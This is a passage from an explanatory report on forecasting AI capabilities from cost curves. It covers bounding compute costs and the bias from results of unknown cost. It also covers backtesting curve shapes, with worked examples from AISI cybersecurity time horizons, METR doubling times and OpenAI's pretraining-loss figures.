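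Falling prices also make the wide cost range matter less for predicting dates. Suppose the question is when a comparable proof will cost less than $1 million. If the true cost was near the lower bound, it already does. If it was $1.5 billion, and the cost of a given result falls five- to thirteenfold a year, as it has on several benchmarks, reaching $1 million will take about three to four and a half years. The 170,000-fold uncertainty about cost therefore shifts the date by at most about four and a half years. This assumes that benchmark price trends apply to research mathematics, which nobody has tested.

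The bounds do not help determine whether a university department could afford the next such proof. The most useful disclosure for that purpose would be the total number of tokens, including failed attempts. It would replace every multiplier in the table and leave mainly the price per token uncertain. On Anthropic's average figures, what customers pay and what the tokens cost to serve differ by a factor of about seven.

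### Choosing a method

The top-down method takes a total from a company's accounts or its chips and divides it among uses. The total includes everything the company paid for, even failed runs and abandoned models, so it gives a firm upper limit. Dividing it is less reliable. Anthropic's filing supports a split between customers and research, but any share for mathematics, or for one theorem, would be a guess. Accounts also arrive late, and by the time investors saw the figures for the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending at more than twice the rate they showed.

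The bottom-up method multiplies the number of tokens by a price per token. It can estimate the cost of a single task, and it works well when someone has counted the tokens, as OpenAI did for its researchers. When the count is incomplete, the estimate tends to be too low, and the error can be very large if only the final answer's tokens are visible.

A forecaster can combine the two by building scenarios from the bottom up, giving each guess a range, and discarding any scenario that costs more than the accounts allow. For the Riemann proof, suppose the multipliers for rewriting and reasoning could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the one for rereading by a factor of two, and the one for failed approaches by a factor of five. If every guess were wrong in the same direction, the total would be off by a factor of 3 × 3 × 2 × 5, or 90, so the cost could be anywhere from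 $280,000 to $2.3 billion.

That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because some will usually cancel. Suppose each range has an 80% chance of containing the true multiplier and the errors are lognormal. The logarithms of the factors then combine like the sides of a right triangle:

√(0.48² + 0.48² + 0.30² + 0.70²) ≈ 1.02

If the errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of 10^1.02, or about 10, and the 80% range runs from roughly $2.5 million to $270 million. But the errors may well not be independent. A proof that was harder than expected would have needed more rewriting, more reasoning and more failed approaches, which would push the range back towards the wider one. The choice of whether to assume independence changes the top of the range more than eightfold, so a forecaster should publish that assumption along with the result.

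The failed approaches contribute the most to the spread, accounting for almost half of the sum under the square root. A better guess about rereading would hardly narrow the range.

### Plotting a result of unknown cost

The simplest mistake is to assume a convenient cost for a result whose cost is unknown and plot it with the others. The imaginary model from earlier scores 40% at $10 per task and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in spending. Suppose that a year later its developer announces that a new model scores 80%, but doesn't disclose the cost. A forecaster who assumes $1,000 per task will expect 60% from the old curve and credit the new model with 20 points of progress. If the developer actually spent $100,000 per task, there has been no progress, because the old curve also gives 80% at that cost.

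Charts with no cost axis have the same problem, called omitted-variable bias. As with the GPQA Diamond scores, part of the yearly rise may have come with higher spending, but on the chart all of it appears to come from better models. For time horizons, the size of the bias depends on the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.6, the rough value from AISI's cybersecurity tests, spending 100 times as much makes the horizon 16 times as long. That is four doublings, or over 14 months of progress at METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

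The bias probably makes progress look faster more often than slower. Developers have more reason to publish the cost of a record result when it is low, because a low cost is good advertising. If they publish costs selectively in this way, the results without a published cost will be more expensive than average, and filling the gaps with typical prices will underestimate their cost. Forecasts of when such results become affordable will then be too early. In the example, if costs fall tenfold a year, a task that really cost $100,000 takes four years to reach $10, but a forecast that assumes it cost $1,000 would give two years.

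Leaving out every result of unknown cost makes the chart a poor guide to what the strongest unreleased models can do, which is what a safety evaluator most wants to know. It is better to draw each such result as a horizontal bar from the lower bound to the upper bound of its cost. Regression methods for interval-censored data, meaning values known only to lie within a range, can use these bars directly, and a very wide bar will barely affect the fitted slope. A forecaster without such software can fit the curve twice, first with the unknown costs at their lower bounds and then at their upper bounds, to see how much the forecast depends on them.

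## How is a capability forecast built from a cost curve, and how is it tested?

A forecaster fits several functions to one cost curve, keeps those that predict results left out of the fit, and adds assumptions about prices and spending to turn budgets into dates. The result should be a range of dates, often a wide one. For cybersecurity tasks that take an expert 100 hours, reasonable assumptions give dates anywhere from July 2026 to early 2036.

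Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have a mixed record. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted the best score on a software benchmark to within about six points almost a year ahead, but their forecast for a test of machine-learning research was far too low. In cybersecurity, new models have repeatedly improved faster than the estimated trend.

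### The procedure

The forecaster first chooses which kind of curve to use. To predict what a larger budget would achieve, they should use a curve of one model's performance at rising token budgets, not a cost frontier, because moving along a cost frontier can also mean changing models.

The test conditions, including the tasks, the scaffold, the feedback and the success rate that defines a horizon, must stay the same at every budget. McFadyen and colleagues gave every model the same selection of up to 100 tasks from each benchmark and, in their main tests, allowed each model 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. They warn that their scores are not directly comparable with published ones. If a forecaster added a developer's own score to one of their curves, the curve might bend for reasons unrelated to spending.

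The next step is to fit several curve shapes to the data. AISI's frontier horizons in cybersecurity, roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million, fit a power law with a scaling exponent α of 0.65. A curve whose exponent shrinks as the budget grows fits them equally well. With a constant exponent, reaching a 100-hour horizon would take 21 times the 50-million-token budget. If the exponent shrinks by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in tokens, it would take 51 times that budget. If the exponent shrinks by 0.2, the horizon peaks at 66 hours, so no budget would reach 100 hours.

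Trends over time need testing too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, except on an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, where a single straight line fitted best. That benchmark gives models five attempts and no external tools, which may have hidden the acceleration. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued for an alternative to the exponential curve that METR fits to its time horizons. METR's latest doubling time is about 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months it first reported, which is evidence against any alternative in which growth had already slowed by February.

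The forecaster then backtests the shapes to decide which to keep, hiding the results at the highest budgets, fitting each shape to the cheaper runs and comparing its predictions with the hidden results. A separate backtest should hide the newest models' results, because a shape that predicts well at higher budgets can still fail on newer models, and vice versa. In the FrontierMath tests, for example, a curve with an early plateau would have predicted the oldest models' results at high budgets but failed on most of their successors. A useful shape should also predict better than a simple rule, such as assuming no further gain, and its 80% ranges should contain about 80% of the hidden results.

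The remaining shapes give the number of tokens needed. To turn that into a date, the forecaster needs a rate at which costs fall and a range for how much someone will pay. Let R be the target horizon divided by today's horizon, S the number of times today's cost that the buyer accepts, and d the yearly fall in cost in natural logarithms. If α is constant, the wait in years is

T = (ln R / α − ln S) / d

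or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The forecaster draws many values of α, S and d from their plausible ranges, calculates T for each draw, and publishes the whole distribution. It should include the share of draws in which the curve never reaches the target.

### An illustration: tasks that take 100 hours

Suppose someone wants to know when AI agents will complete cybersecurity tasks that take an expert 100 hours. They can start from AISI's July 2026 figure, a task length of 14 hours at 50 million tokens with an 80% success rate. The numbers that follow illustrate the method and are not a prediction.

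Going from 14 hours to 100 is a sevenfold step, like going from 2 hours to 14, so at the same α it takes roughly another twentyfold increase in tokens, to about a billion. This assumes that both steps are equally hard for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian provide some support for that assumption. They found that the difficulty of METR's software tasks rises almost steadily with the logarithm of human time above 30 minutes.

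The table adds a lower and a higher α because AISI's two budgets leave the exponent uncertain. The last three columns give the number of years from July 2026 until the larger run costs as much as a 50-million-token run did in July 2026.

| α | Times the budget | Tokens per attempt | Costs fall 13-fold a year | Costs fall 5-fold a year | Costs fall 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 360 million | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
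| 0.65 | 21 | 1 billion | 1.2 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 136 | 6.8 billion | 1.9 | 3.1 | 9.6 |

The thirteenfold rate is Epoch AI's estimate for the cost of a fixed score. The 1.7-fold rate, or 0.51 log points a year, is Zhu's current estimate for list prices. Zhu's estimate in the first version of the paper was 0.73 log points a year, which would make the waits 2.7 to 6.7 years.

A developer willing to pay 100 times more would not have to wait if α is 0.65 or 1. If α is 0.4, the run costs 136 times as much, so the developer would have to wait for prices to fall by about a quarter, which takes between six weeks and seven months at the rates in the table. The largest developers buy so much computing that they could easily afford a hundredfold increase on a few important tasks.

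Even the larger budgets are lower than human pay. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. With α at 0.65, a 100-hour task would cost between about $200 and $1,200, compared with $12,000 for a person at $120 an hour. With α at 0.4, the most expensive run would still cost less than $8,200. If the curve holds, a company choosing between an agent and a person has no reason to wait until the agent costs $10.

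AISI cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, in which models try to rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not. The work would have taken a human engineer weeks. This shows that a model can make use of such a budget on one kind of software task, but not that it would succeed at 80% of 100-hour cybersecurity tasks.

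The starting point is uncertain too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published before the 14-hour estimate, reports that the longest task in the cybersecurity suite took an expert 12 hours and that only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, 14 hours is longer than any task in the suite. If α is still 0.65, reaching 100 hours takes 21 times the budget from a horizon of 14 hours, but 60 times if the true horizon was 7 hours and 7 times if it was 28.

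Combining the three values of α, the three rates in the table and three amounts buyers might pay (1, 10 or 100 times today's cost) gives a simple distribution of dates. If all 27 combinations are equally likely, a third involve no wait, one in nine involves a wait of more than five years, and the median wait is about seven months. A real forecast would give the combinations different weights and allow for a plateau. With a 20% chance that the curve flattens before 100 hours, the median rises to 14 months.

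### Which unknown matters most

For a buyer who will pay only today's cost, the forecast wait depends most on how fast costs fall. With α at 0.65 and costs falling fivefold a year, the wait is 1.9 years. Changing only α gives waits from 1.2 to 3.1 years, while changing only the rate at which costs fall gives waits from 1.2 to 5.9 years.

Buyers who can spend more don't have to wait as long. A buyer who will pay no more than today's cost waits 1.9 years, while one who will pay ten times as much waits about five months. A buyer who will pay 21 times today's cost doesn't wait at all, so the rate at which costs fall doesn't affect when they can buy.

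The right rate also depends on the question. Zhu's rate follows token prices, so it is better suited to estimating when a billion tokens will cost what 50 million do now. A forecaster who cares only about the result, however many tokens it takes, should prefer Epoch AI's faster rate, but using it here assumes that a current model could already reach a 100-hour horizon at some price.

### When a new model changes the curve

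The table assumes that the curve does not change. If a new model doubles the horizon to 28 hours at 50 million tokens, the 100-hour run needs 3.6 times that budget when α is 1, 7 times when it is 0.65 and 24 times when it is 0.4. The reduction is largest at the lowest α, where doubling the horizon by using more tokens would have taken the most tokens. A steeper curve also reduces the required budget. Raising α from 0.65 to 0.8 while the 14-hour point stays fixed cuts it from 21 times 50 million tokens to 12 times.

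New models could also raise the horizon to 100 hours without a larger budget. Going from 14 hours to 100 takes 2.8 doublings, or about ten months at METR's rate of 3.6 months per doubling and 13 months at the 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026 for a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Both are shorter than all but one of the waits in the table, so a forecast that leaves out new models will probably predict too late a date. However, METR's rate applies to 50% horizons, and a comment on *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that the 50% and 80% horizons, which used to rise together, have started to diverge.

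Applying in full both the thirteenfold yearly fall in cost and the rise in horizon at a fixed budget would count some progress twice, because newer models' token savings contribute to both. It is safer to forecast each new generation's curve in tokens, then convert tokens to dollars at a rate that follows only token prices.

Some improvements are too abrupt for this method to predict. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol's success curve would have been flat at zero, so extending it would not have predicted the Astra models' success. A measure of partial progress, such as the number of steps an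 agent completes, might have given some warning.

### A forecast that left out inference spending

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast agents' scores for January 2026 from release dates. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They fitted a straight line to the frontier models' ratings over time, and an S-shaped curve to the relationship between rating and benchmark score:

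rating = a + b × date

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + n × rating))

The release date stands in for everything that makes newer models better, such as more training compute and better algorithms. The formulas have no term for spending on each task, so the researchers warned that their forecasts might be too low.

They chose the method after backtesting six approaches on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then used each approach to predict every group after the first from all the earlier groups. For frontier models, the chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the release date. Replacing the ratings with a summary of each model's scores on other benchmarks cut the error to 8.2 points, but not every frontier model had the necessary scores.

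Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Median survey forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, well within the method's typical error. The RE-Bench forecast was 0.40 too low. Pimpale and colleagues took the highest achievable score on RE-Bench to be 1.67, so the error was 24% of the scale, about two and a half times the typical error in the backtest. They had expected agents to match human experts, at a score of 1, around December 2026, but agents did so about a year earlier. That date was inside the forecast's 95% range, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033 and was too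 wide to help with most decisions.

Leaving out inference spending may explain why the two errors went in opposite directions. Agents on RE-Bench can see their scores as they work, so they gain from further attempts. Extra tokens probably matter less for SWE-bench Verified, since McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from raising the usual budget on the related SWE-Bench Pro. But spending may not account for the whole RE-Bench error, because the forecast relied on results from METR, which had put little effort into getting the best performance from each model.

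The backtest could not have revealed this problem. Its six benchmarks tested skills such as answering science questions, solving mathematics problems and following instructions, but the forecasts were for agents that use tools over many steps. Some of its test periods were as short as two months, while the forecasts were for 11 months ahead. Extending a curve is safer when the backtest uses the same kind of task as the forecast and covers a similar length of time.

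The forecast date depends heavily on the scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues also ran models with a simple scaffold, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with it, compared with 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. Their forecast for reaching 90% was March 2026 when they included the best public results and January 2028 for the simple scaffold alone. A forecaster therefore has to say which setup a date applies to. Some of the apparent progress behind the earlier date may also have come from better scaffolds instead of better models, because the public results used many different scaffolds.

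AI Futures Project was also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Its AI 2027 scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Survey respondents, however, underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity problems, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Because the errors ran in opposite directions, adjusting all the forecasts up or all of them down would not have corrected both.

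Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score may not show how many usable solutions a model will produce. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. At that rate, a model that scores 80.9% would produce usable solutions for only about 40% of the tasks.

### Doubling times that went out of date within months

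In November 2025, AISI estimated that cybersecurity horizons double every 8 months at a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months. Over one year, the first rate lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold and the second 5.9-fold. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. If that model was close to the frontier, a doubling time of 8 months would have put the frontier at 29 minutes by April 2026, and a doubling time of 4.7 months would have put it at 45 minutes. The actual horizon was roughly 2 hours. Because the token limit did not change, higher spending on each task cannot explain the difference.

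AISI tested whether its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out each one in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over the same period. These checks showed that the estimate described past models well, but not whether the next models would follow the same trend. Testing that requires fitting the trend to older models and predicting newer ones, as in the backtest above. A trend fitted in November 2025 would have failed this test by the following spring.

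The tasks were also too easy to show the limits of the two new models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. With so few failures, the upper ends of both models' estimated ranges were very high, and AISI could not tell whether the models represented an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. A cost curve has the same problem when success rates are near 100%, so a usable curve needs tasks that the model still fails at the highest budget.

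### A long trend that changed pace

Trends in how developers train AI models can also change suddenly. A model first learns to predict text in pretraining, then learns to solve problems through reinforcement learning. Developers measure how well a model predicts text with a loss called log-perplexity, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures for 13 models, which all predicted text from the same set of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

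Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these results for METR, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Extending the earlier line from February to November would have predicted a fall of 0.017, but the later line falls by 0.117 over those nine months.

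The exact ratio depends on how the forecaster fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. Some of the change may also come from the measurement. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. During the period, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for that.

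If the acceleration is real, it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. If this one-time catch-up explains the acceleration, extending the new line could overestimate progress as badly as the old line underestimated it.

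Techkoll notes that two capability indexes combining many benchmarks, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break in early 2026. In a preliminary note, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Models can use tokens flexibly on both indexes, so scores could keep rising through better reasoning while the loss barely changed. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, since GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

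Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Techkoll reports Kaplan as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models with almost no change in loss.

Better pretraining would probably raise a model's scores even at small budgets, while better use of tokens would make its cost curve steeper. These changes imply different gains from further spending, but a forecaster with results at only one budget cannot tell them apart. Measuring every generation at several budgets would show which change occurred and help the forecaster decide whether to raise the whole curve for the next model or increase its slope.

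Fitting one trend to several developers' models can also hide why the trend changed. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled its pace in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up only in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead. The frontier trend can therefore change when one developer adopts a method that another already uses, even if nobody has found a new source of progress. A forecaster can instead fit each developer's models separately and allow each trend to change pace. If these trends give forecast dates years apart, the published range should cover all of them.
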